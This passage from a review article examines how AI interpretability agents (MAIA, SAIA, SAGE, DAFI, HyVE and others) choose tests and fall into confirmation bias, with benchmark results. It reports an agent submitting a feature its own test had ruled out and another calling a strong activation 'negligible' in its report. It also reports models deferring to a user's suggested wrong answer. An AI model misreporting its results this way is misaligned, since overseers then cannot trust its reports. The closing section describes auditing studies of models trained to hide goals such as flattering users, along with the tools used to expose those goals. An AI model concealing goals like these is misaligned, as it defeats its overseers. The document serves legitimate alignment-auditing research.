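| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
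| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The small negative values in the last three rows are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, from this comparison because too many of its responses were missing.

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna included the name the user suggested in 79 percent of its searches, compared with 14 percent when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matches keywords, so including the name returns documents that mention it. Such a search works like a positive test, but the model may just have copied a word from the question. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often didn't open them.

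MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku went wrong mostly in how they used the evidence. When the user had suggested the wrong answer, MiniMax still gave that answer in roughly 45 percent of the trials in which it had opened an opposing document. Counting an agent's positive and negative tests would miss this kind of failure.

Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points and Sol's by 40. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened hardly any more opposing documents. MiniMax opened 7 points more of them, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. So an agent that looks at more counter-evidence does not necessarily reach a better answer.

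Xiao and Yu point out that the models may have trusted the user or tried to please them, so the effect may not be confirmation bias. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the only detectable change in accuracy was an improvement for GLM-5. But the people and events were fictional, so the models had little basis for a hypothesis and little reason to keep one.

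### From games to units

A model playing the FALSIFYBENCH games is in a similar position to an agent whose exemplars suggest too narrow a label, such as "dogs in snow" for a unit that responds to all dogs. But labels can also be too broad, as "English negative contractions" was, so the games don't provide a target ratio for interpretability agents.

Controlled tasks probably make negative tests look more productive than they would be for a typical feature. A random triple has about a 70 percent chance of containing a multiple of 3, so when that is the rule, a model that has guessed a narrower one can easily find a counterexample by chance. But a feature that is active on 1 or 2 percent of inputs will be inactive on almost any random input outside its label. The "think in opposites" prompt should transfer to features better than a general instruction to run negative tests, because it resembles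 the small, targeted changes that Wason recommended.

The difficulty with AND rules also matters here because a unit may fire only when two things appear together. For example, a unit that fires only for a dog in snow won't fire for a dog on grass or for an empty snowfield. An agent that tests the two parts separately could conclude that neither matters. Samiei and colleagues' AND games had only four objects to choose from, far fewer than the things that might matter in a photograph. GPT-5 solved nearly all of these games, but four of the other five models solved fewer than half.

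For an interpretability agent, an auditor can calculate the conclusive falsification rate without knowing the correct label, by comparing what the agent predicted from its label with what the unit did. The ratio of negative to positive tests requires only the predictions. Because labels are vaguer than number rules and activations vary in strength, both measures require the agent to state its prediction before each test, including how strong an activation counts as a response.

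Models differ so much that an auditor can't assume an agent has a particular bias just because it runs on a language model. The differences between models in the search experiment matter most for agents that start from an existing label, such as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's, which revises a one-shot label. If the model driving such an agent treats the label the way GPT-5.6 Luna treated the user's suggestion, the agent may look mainly for inputs that match the label.

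## What agents do when they explain neurons and features

The first benchmark for interpretability agents gave them hidden rules to discover, much like the games researchers later used to study test choice. Agents now work on real neurons and features and often design good contrasts, but several of the best-documented failures happened after the agent had run the right test.

### Functions with known answers

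Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND from more than 2,000 small functions that imitate what parts of a neural network might do. Some functions score a word by how closely it relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Others return facts, such as the capital of a country, sometimes with an exception, such as returning "undefined" for South American countries. An agent runs each function on inputs it chooses and then describes what the function does. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately.

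In the road transport example, the agent began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored highly. Over three more rounds it tried other vehicles, including near misses such as "boat" and "helicopter". These were sensible tests, and the agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. But "train" had scored only 0.13, compared with 0.98 for "bus", so the agent already had evidence that this label was too broad.

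It made a worse mistake with a numeric function. It measured the output at every whole number from −50 to 50, and the output dropped sharply from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 0.76 at an input of 8. But it reported that the drop came between inputs of −6 and 0.

Other failures came from the choice of inputs. For some numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the output with noise over an interval 5 to 20 units long. Agents could miss this interval, since testing every 25th number can skip it entirely. Agents also tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing if the hidden concept is *The New York Times*.

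Schwettmann and colleagues gave the models ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, to see how much a better start would help. The table shows how often a second model, using only the finished description, picked the matching example out of three. Random guessing would succeed about a third of the time.

| Function and model | Agent with no exemplars | Exemplars, no experiments | Exemplars, then experiments |
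|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Concepts, GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Facts, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Facts, GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Once GPT-4 had exemplars, running experiments did not improve its performance on concepts. The hard part was finding any input that activated the function, and the exemplars included two such inputs. Experiments helped GPT-4 more with facts, perhaps because ten exemplars can easily leave out an exception like South America.

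### MAIA

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the following year, works on image models. It uses GPT-4V, which accepts images as input, to write short Python programs that fetch exemplars, generate images with Stable Diffusion, edit them and measure activations. After receiving a program's results, GPT-4V writes another program or gives its final label. For a neuron that seemed to respond to bow ties, for instance, MAIA generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

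MAIA also decides which results to log, and results it leaves out are unavailable to later experiments. An agent with this kind of log could lose an inconvenient result before it writes its report.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA against known answers by making 85 synthetic neurons from software that detects named objects. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments, or to one only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched better. They preferred MAIA's description in 73 percent of comparisons with MILAN, a one-shot labelling system, and in 53 percent of comparisons with human experts, who used the same tools on a quarter of the neurons.

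On real neurons, the researchers used each label to write prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and for neutral pictures, such as a red bus. For the image classifier ResNet-152, pictures matching MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN and 4.15 for the human experts. This measure can favour a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all water but most strongly to coral reefs, pictures matching the label "coral reefs" will produce high activations, and testing a red bus will not show that the neuron also responds to other water.

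The researchers also tested MAIA with fewer tools, and it did worse with only exemplars or only generated pictures than with both. Replacing Stable Diffusion with a better image generator, DALL-E 3, raised the average activation from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for the image model CLIP, but lowered it slightly for a third model, DINO. MAIA's image editor was unreliable at removing objects, so the researchers instructed MAIA to ask for replacements instead.

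These results show that experiments can improve a label, but not whether MAIA chose its experiments well. Its choices are easier to judge on a different task. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against its own kind of background, then asked MAIA which of 50 neurons detected a breed and which relied on the background. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different settings, and if a neuron's exemplars shared a background, it checked whether the background was activating the neuron.

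MAIA kept 22 neurons. A classifier using only those neurons was right on 83.7 percent of pictures with new pairings of breed and background, compared with 70.5 percent for 22 neurons picked at random and 75.7 percent for 22 picked by a standard statistical method. But the instructions had defined both kinds of neuron, so MAIA did not have to think of the rival explanation itself.

### The underwater image

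In the documented case of confirmation bias in MAIA, the agent generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the neuron's exemplars had. It then stopped experimenting and gave a label specific to that picture, without testing whether a more general one would fit. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that this happens "in some scenarios", but don't say how often.

MAIA treated its search as activation maximization, as if finding the input that most activated the neuron were enough to establish what it responds to. More underwater pictures would probably not have corrected a label that was too narrow. MAIA needed to test the other things shown in the exemplars, or the same scene out of the water.

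The software may have made MAIA more likely to stop experimenting. According to its documentation, when activations fall below a threshold based on the exemplars, the log can include an instruction to continue experimenting. An image that produces a higher activation than all the exemplars would not trigger that instruction, even though one unusually strong response is a good reason to investigate further.

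### Describing results blind

To limit confirmation bias, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA a separate copy of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. MAIA can prompt this copy to describe the part of a picture that activated the neuron, or what several pictures have in common. If MAIA has hypothesized that a neuron detects dogs, it may interpret a blurry brown patch as a dog, while the second copy, which hasn't been given that hypothesis, may just report brown fur.

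This addresses bias in reading results, but not in how MAIA chooses which pictures to generate, when to stop or what to report. In the underwater case, a blind observer would have correctly described an underwater scene, but the label would still have been too narrow.

MAIA also chooses when to request a blind description, and Rott Shaham and colleagues observed it doing so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. An agent that is confident in a wrong label may never request one. Running the blind description automatically after every experiment would fix that but require more model calls. The researchers did not test MAIA without blind descriptions, so it is unknown how much they help. The shortened MAIA instructions in *AnyBottle* do not list blind description as a tool.

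### Agents that must look for counterexamples

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor to MAIA whose conclusions must be tested before it can finish. SAIA looks for things image classifiers rely on besides the object itself, such as a beach behind a bench. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for twenty pictures. If the conclusion is right, ten should score high, and the other ten, which show the object without the attribute, should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the results and resumes experimenting, for up to ten rounds.

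In one run, SAIA concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings. A check of this conclusion showed that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. The instructions for the check attribute the hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more willing to criticise it.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers with known dependencies. When the dependency was strong, a language model given the true answer chose SAIA's description over each baseline's in roughly 60 percent of comparisons. One baseline was a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model. Another ran ten such agents and kept the best description, so it is less likely that SAIA did better only because it ran more experiments.

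A smaller test with ten more classifiers shows which mistakes the check can catch. Five classifiers needed two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes for four of them. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both for one of these classifiers. The MAIA-style agent never found both.

Positive and negative tests explain this difference well. Suppose SAIA concludes that a classifier favours wooden benches. If the bench must also be on a beach to score high, the label is too broad, and many pictures of wooden benches will score low. If any bench on a beach also scores high, the label is too narrow, and only a picture of a non-wooden bench on a beach can reveal the error. The ten low-scoring pictures may not include one, and if they do, a single picture will barely change the average. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA probably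 stopped after finding one attribute. With only five classifiers of each kind, the exact percentages are unreliable.

SAIA was also less accurate when the dependency was unusual, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the prior beliefs of the model driving SAIA probably limited the hypotheses it considered, and they call this a source of confirmation bias. Running more negative tests may not help if the agent never generates the right hypothesis.

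Text features are easier to test, because the agent only has to write a sentence. SAGE, Han and colleagues' agent, writes positive tests by default, but it is also instructed to write negative controls. For one feature with the one-shot label "multithreading synchronization", SAGE confirmed that the feature responded to locks in several programming languages. It then tried "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, and added that limit to the label.

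Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot labels on features from three language models. They measured how often new text written from a label strongly activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activations on held-out text. On average across twelve layers, SAGE's labels scored 0.59 on the first measure, compared with 0.30 for one-shot labels, and 0.71 on the second, compared with 0.64. A narrower label can improve the first measure without covering more of what activates the feature, so the larger gain may come partly from narrower labels.

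Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, present DAFI, an agent that measures both kinds of error separately. It calculates

input score = 2CR / (C + R),

where C is the share of positive prompts that activate the feature and R is the share of near misses that do not. A label with perfect C but an R of 0.5 scores only 0.67. A low C suggests that the label is too broad, and a low R suggests that it is too narrow. The agent uses these results to decide what to revise or test next, and the label passes only if both are at least 0.8.

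DAFI's input score averaged 91.4 percent over 100 features, compared with 78.3 percent for SAGE. But DAFI revises its labels to raise this score, so it was likely to have some advantage. Claude Code, a general coding agent, ran without a budget limit and reached 94.0 percent on 25 features, but it used about 17 times as much text per feature.

DAFI can also insert every word or word fragment in the target model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the word, to see which ones activate the feature. This resembles Klayman and Ha's positive target test because it finds activating inputs without relying on the current label. As DAFI revised its labels, their average score rose from 72.7 to 88.5 percent when it started from this evidence, and from 82.1 to 91.4 percent when it started from ordinary exemplars. The search covers the whole vocabulary but very few contexts,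 so it may miss features that respond to longer passages.

### SAEScientist-Bench

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, reversed the usual task. They gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and asked them to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time, and the software either lists the features that respond most strongly to them or measures the responses of features the agent names. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers. Each of ten agent configurations attempted every task three times.

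Tan and colleagues compare the agent's choice with a reference feature that they call the expert. They took some of these from public presets and chose the others by testing candidates. Each choice receives three scores:

- Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts that express the concept. If r is its average position and rₑ is the expert feature's, the score is 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ). Matching the expert gives 100.
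- Activation measures selectivity. Let A be the chance that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does, with ties counting as half. The score is 100 × max(0, 2A − 1), so perfect separation gives 100 and chance gives 0.
- Steering measures whether steering with the feature makes Gemma's answers express the concept. A language model rates the answers from 0 to 4. If T is the average rating with steering, and B is the higher of the averages with no steering and with a random direction, the score is 100 × max(0, (T − B) / 4).

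The table lists the agents in order of their average across the three scores. It also shows how many different texts each agent wrote and how many features it tested directly, on average.

| Agent's model | Rank | Activation | Steering | Texts written | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feature | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 78 | 80 |
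| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 51 | 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 83 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 115 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 51 | 23 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 33 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 88 | 22 |

The agents scored close to the expert features on selectivity but only about half as high on steering. The steering gap is weak evidence that the agents chose tests poorly, because they could measure activations but could not try steering. The selectivity comparison also favours the expert features, because Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts when checking those features.

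Agents that ran more tests did not reliably do better. Kimi K3 tested 39 texts and had the highest average score, while GPT-5.6 Luna tested 88 and had the lowest. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the expert feature almost equally often, 25 and 24 times, although Sonnet left it untested in 21 attempts where it appeared in its search results, compared with five for Opus. Opus more often tested the expert feature and then chose another, doing so in 27 of its 60 attempts, compared with nine for Sonnet.

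### Good contrasts and misread results

Individual cases partly explain why more testing did not always help. While looking for a feature that represents cats, Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on a sentence about a cat, compared with 31.0 for the expert feature. It then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", on which the candidate scored 44.0 and 24.5 and the expert feature scored 1.3 and 0. Opus correctly rejected the candidate. Testing more sentences about cats might never have distinguished it from the expert feature.

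Another agent's results cast doubt on Tan and colleagues' claim that the rejected feature detects the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, Kimi K3 rejected a feature with the same number in the same layer after the feature scored 35.3 on an English passage about a market and 39.8 on a Spanish translation. Neither passage contains "cat". If this is the same feature, it probably responds to a wide range of text. Every example Tan and colleagues give for their explanation contains those letters, so none could have revealed a response to text without them.

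GPT-5.6 Sol's search for a Portuguese feature was unusually careful. Sol rejected one candidate because it scored 33.8 on a passage about Sunday mornings but 0 on a restaurant booking. The feature Sol chose responded to both passages, but did not respond to Spanish or to English text about the Portuguese language. Sol also tested whether the feature responded to connected text or only to individual words. Its activation rose from 1.0 to 8.5 as Sol extended "Obrigado" into a full sentence, but reached only 2.6 on a list of Portuguese words.

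Sol's tests had also exposed a flaw in the expert feature, which scored 33.7 on the English text about Portuguese, more than on either Portuguese passage. Kimi K3 chose the expert feature after a similar check with an English text about Portugal, on which the feature scored 0. Sol had found the more revealing counterexample, but its choice averaged 64.2, while Kimi's averaged 95.0. Sol lost almost all its points on rank, because its feature's activations were weak. The benchmark's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent chose its tests.

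On the same task, Opus 5 ran a good test but misread the result. It wrote one passage in Portuguese and translated it into Spanish and English. The feature it chose scored 3.8 on the Portuguese, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English, which ruled it out. Opus submitted the feature anyway and received an average score of 13.9.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a clinical symptoms feature. It tested candidate features on texts about hospital administration, drug chemistry and a customer complaint, and rejected several candidates for good reasons. But the feature it chose scored 70.3 on a patient's history that mentioned no symptoms, and GLM called this response negligible in its report. When the researchers steered Gemma with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, it answered as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

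An agent can also take a counterexample too seriously. In a search for a feature representing property listings, Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a candidate because it responded to advertisements for other things. On the evaluation texts, that candidate separated listings from controls perfectly, while the one they preferred did not. A feature can respond weakly to many controls and still respond much more strongly to the right texts. The expert features were active on 61 percent of the most confusable controls, yet almost always more active on texts that expressed the concept. (The rejected feature had a drawback that activations could not show: steering with it produced broken or repetitive text more often.)

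### What is measured and what is anecdote

These results cannot settle whether interpretability agents mainly run positive tests, meaning experiments they expect to agree with their hypotheses, because none of them includes the share of an agent's tests that were positive. The scores are mostly for final labels or chosen features. Tan and colleagues count texts, but they do not separate the texts the agent expected to activate a feature from its controls.

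SAIA's results are the best evidence here that changing the tests improves the explanation, because the comparison kept the tools and the driving model the same. But the agent also received extra instructions and feedback, so the gain may not come from the negative tests alone.

The underwater picture, the door lock and the individual SAEScientist-Bench searches show that agents can stop too early, find a decisive contrast or misread one. But the researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often each happens. SAEScientist-Bench has records of 600 searches containing 49,407 text entries. Someone could classify those entries by what the agent expected, then check how often it changed its mind when a result contradicted that expectation.

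## What agents do when they explain circuits and hidden behaviours

An agent explains a neuron or feature by predicting which inputs will activate it. It explains a component of a circuit by working out what the component contributes to a calculation, and the best evidence comes from changing the component and measuring the effect on the model's output. Some agents skip that step, and others run interventions that would have given the same result even if their hypothesis were wrong.

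### Six circuits that people had already explained

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits, which had 8 to 64 components each. The agent studied each component separately and made 6,382 tool calls in total. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one that human researchers had given for the same circuit.

The one-shot system did about as well as the agent. Software ran a standard set of experiments on ten prompts with the same tools, including activation patching with randomly chosen second prompts, and Claude interpreted all the results in a single pass. This suggests that letting the agent choose its experiments added little to the final score. The comparison doesn't show whether experiments themselves help, because both systems had experimental results.

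The score is also too coarse to show much about the experiments. One circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The human explanation gives its components only two roles. Eight attention heads fetch the starting year, and four MLP layers, which process each word position separately, favour later years. An agent that guessed one role for every head and the other for every MLP could match this explanation perfectly without running an experiment.

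A careful agent can lose marks because the human explanations it is graded against are not always right. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. In another circuit, a head that supposedly retrieves the correct object attended most strongly to that object in 2 percent of 500 examples.

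### One round of experiments

Haklay and colleagues print one full round, for a GPT-2 head that helps the model work out who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". The agent saw from its initial results that the head attends to the recipient's name. Its hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient after a verb of giving, that it finds the person who is not acting regardless of the verb, and that it finds the first person named if that person is not acting.

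One of its new prompts was "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". This is a good test because if the head attends to Michael, the verb doesn't have to be one of giving and the person doesn't have to come first, which leaves only the second of those three hypotheses. If the head doesn't attend to Michael, the agent can't tell whether the verb or the order of the names was responsible.

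Another experiment was supposed to show whether the order of the names matters. One of its two prompts was "Kenneth and Ryan went to the house. Ryan gave a ring to", and the other had the same structure. In both, the recipient is the first person named, so all three hypotheses predict the same result. The agent needed a prompt in which Ryan, named first, gives the ring to Kenneth. An auditor who read only the experiment's stated purpose would have counted it as a test between rival hypotheses.

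The agent did accept some results that contradicted its hypotheses. In one experiment on this circuit, it wrote a prompt about a company sending a proposal to a client "to confirm" that the head responds to grammatical roles. In its final report, the agent wrote that the head works for human names and fails for companies. The agent's instructions partly explain its tests, because they tell it to design experiments that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses and they require patching.

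### The memorized circuit and the noise test

An agent could also do well by recalling a published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any tools, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. Claude did not recognise a different circuit, which tracks the contents of boxes, but it guessed a mechanism broadly similar to the published one.

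To find out whether Claude was using the results or its memory, the researchers corrupted the results before the systems saw them. For a noise share α between 0 and 1, each system received

(1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result,

where the shuffled result contains the same numbers in random order. Accuracy hardly changed up to a noise share of 0.7 and fell sharply above it. If Claude had relied only on memory, accuracy would have stayed level even when the results were pure noise.

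The level stretch is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives the right name 0.8 of its attention. At a noise share of 0.7, the name keeps at least 0.24, while the shuffled copy adds 0.56 to a random word. In any single prompt, the random word usually looks more important. But over ten prompts, the right name scores at least 0.24 every time while the larger peak falls on different words, so a system that compares prompts can still find the pattern. At a noise share of 0.9, the name may keep only 0.08.

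The one-shot system's accuracy fell in the same way, so the test shows that both systems used their results, at least on this circuit. It cannot show whether the agent's choice of experiments mattered. Testing that would require giving the agent true results from experiments that someone else had chosen, matched in number and kind to its own.

### Scoring explanations by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no human explanation. Both systems sort a circuit's components into groups that supposedly do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the researchers swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ), then separately the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between the heads is

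½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next word.

A grouping scores well if heads are close to their own group and far from the others. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, average scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, from 0.02 to 0.21 for human groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groupings, and from −0.09 to 0.02 for the one-shot system's.

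This score does not reward an agent for repeating a published description. But it applies only to the groups, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly and misdescribed all of them would still score well. It also does not measure how the agent arrived at the groups.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoid memorized answers by using circuits that nobody has published explanations for. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers trained to follow short programs, so the researchers know what each of the 163 components does. One model, for example, computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, states a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, and writes and runs the code. It can try up to three hypotheses per component.

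The table shows how HyVE performed when run with four different models. The first two rows give human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, for a sample of 17 components. The other rows cover the whole benchmark.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis fits the observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
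| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| The same, without the validation stage | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |

The three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that fit what they had seen, but their plans for testing those hypotheses were less reliable. The scores for plans are rough because the two raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores each time.

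### A plan that does not test its hypothesis

One of the benchmark's models multiplies every number in a list by the length of the list, so it turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. The component under study computes the length, but HyVE hypothesized that the component applies a non-linear transformation to each number. HyVE planned to test this by ablating the component's three most active neurons and checking whether another neuron affected the output.

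The agent plans a causal experiment, but the outcome doesn't help test the hypothesis. If the component matters to the task, disabling its neurons will probably damage the output whether the component transforms numbers or measures the list. The instructions HyVE gives the agent even state that earlier analysis found all the listed components causally relevant. Predicting damage from ablation is therefore as uninformative as predicting, in the reef example, that the unit will fire for another reef.

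Patching could have distinguished the two explanations. The agent could have run the model on 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, copied the component's activation at the first number, and inserted it at the same position in a run on 2, 4, 6. Both lists have 2 at that position, so the first output should remain 6 if the component only transforms that number. If the component carries the list's length, the first output should change to 10.

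Other plans test only part of a hypothesis. For a model that flags words such as "offer" and "free" as spam, HyVE hypothesized that a component combines information from earlier words. It planned to interfere with the component at spam words and expected accuracy to fall. But accuracy would also fall if the component checked each word on its own, as it does. Keeping the word "free" and changing the words before it would have tested whether the component uses earlier words.

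HyVE's test of a component in the model that counts "x" was much better. To test the hypothesis that the component detects whether a letter is "x", HyVE copied the component's activation from an "x" to another letter and vice versa. It predicted that the output would change as if the letter itself had changed, and the output did, with 97 to 99 percent of the full effect. If the component had been important in some other way, replacing its activation would probably have disrupted the output without producing this specific change.

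HyVE's instructions also tell it to reject a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous. This guards against counting unclear results as support, but it does not help when an uninformative test gives a clear result.

### What the validation stage adds

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without validation, so its first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation. The share of tasks it described correctly fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. GPT-5.4 had the best plans but gained little from them, probably because almost half of its code failed to run. Its 3-point difference could also be due to chance, because its accuracy varied by about 4 points between repeated runs on a smaller set of tasks.

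The larger gains are better evidence that testing helps than the comparison between Haklay and colleagues' two systems, because the correct answers are known and the driving model stays the same. But validation also gives HyVE more time on each component and up to two more hypotheses. Khan and colleagues did not compare sound plans with poor ones on the same components, so some of the gain may come simply from having another try.

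Removing the observation stage instead lowered Claude's accuracy even more, by 18 points. A test can refute a bad hypothesis, but the agent still needs evidence to form a better one.

### Not testing, and testing only for agreement

HyVE has to plan an intervention for every component. To see what an agent does without that requirement, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same model as HyVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code made a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observations alone, and in the remaining four it never loaded the model under study and inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs.

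Claude Code and HyVE each described the whole task correctly 76.7 percent of the time. An agent can often guess the task from the examples, for instance when 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18. HyVE was better at describing what individual components do, which is harder to infer from the examples.

An agent that never intervenes has a different fault from one that intervenes only where it expects the result to agree with its hypothesis. Claude Code's 16 cases without an intervention are not evidence that it favoured its own hypotheses, because it may have judged that it had done enough. An auditor can detect a missing intervention by checking whether one took place, and developers can largely prevent the problem by making one mandatory. The ablation planned for the list-length model shows the second fault and would pass that check, so the auditor also has to ask what the result would have been if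 the hypothesis were false.

Failed code is a separate problem. If GPT-5.4 plans a revealing experiment and the program crashes, the choice of test was sound, but the agent has no result that could change its explanation. Counting the attempt as a completed test would overstate how much the agent tested that explanation, but the crash isn't evidence of bias either.

### A refuted hypothesis in a natural model

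Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Using Claude, HyVE hypothesized that one attention head was a main route for the third number. Ablating the head did not reduce accuracy, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads were disabled.

HyVE derived a new prediction from that revision, that ablating the head would matter once the other two were disabled. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy fell from 41 percent with the other two heads disabled to 12 percent with all three disabled. Without a prediction that could fail, the revision could have been an excuse, since calling a component a backup explains why removing it does nothing.

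Raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, and Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the benchmark, had only one. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output pointed towards that answer. The last MLP layer in the circuit was chosen to expose this mistake. Its output points strongly towards the correct sum, but disabling the layer lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent.

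### Searching a whole model for planted behaviours

Some agents have to find out what is wrong with a model without being told which part to examine or what kind of problem to look for. Researchers test them on models they have trained to have a hidden goal or habit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator that talks to such a model, searches its training data and inspects its features. The investigator found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs. Anthropic reports that it "struggles with fixating on early hypotheses", much as MAIA settled on its underwater picture, but does not report how often this happened.

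Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *AuditBench* about how agents use evidence. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An agent driven by Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of a run and succeeded if any was right, so it could pursue one wrong idea for a long time and still succeed with another.

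Agents often underused helpful tools. One tool lets the agent give the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, which can reveal things the model hides in conversation. In two thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary of the work that even when a tool produced useful evidence, agents often called it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

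Agents also used some tools in ways that could reveal little. One tool lets the agent write the opening words of the model's reply, which can push the model into saying something it would normally avoid. Agents often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway, so the reply was likely to be ordinary whether or not the model had a hidden behaviour.

With only the standard chat tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs, and adding the plain-text tool did not help. When a second model wrote a varied set of texts for that tool, the success rate rose to 58.0 percent. This gave the agent many more outputs as well as more varied ones, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Most of the improvement was on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it.

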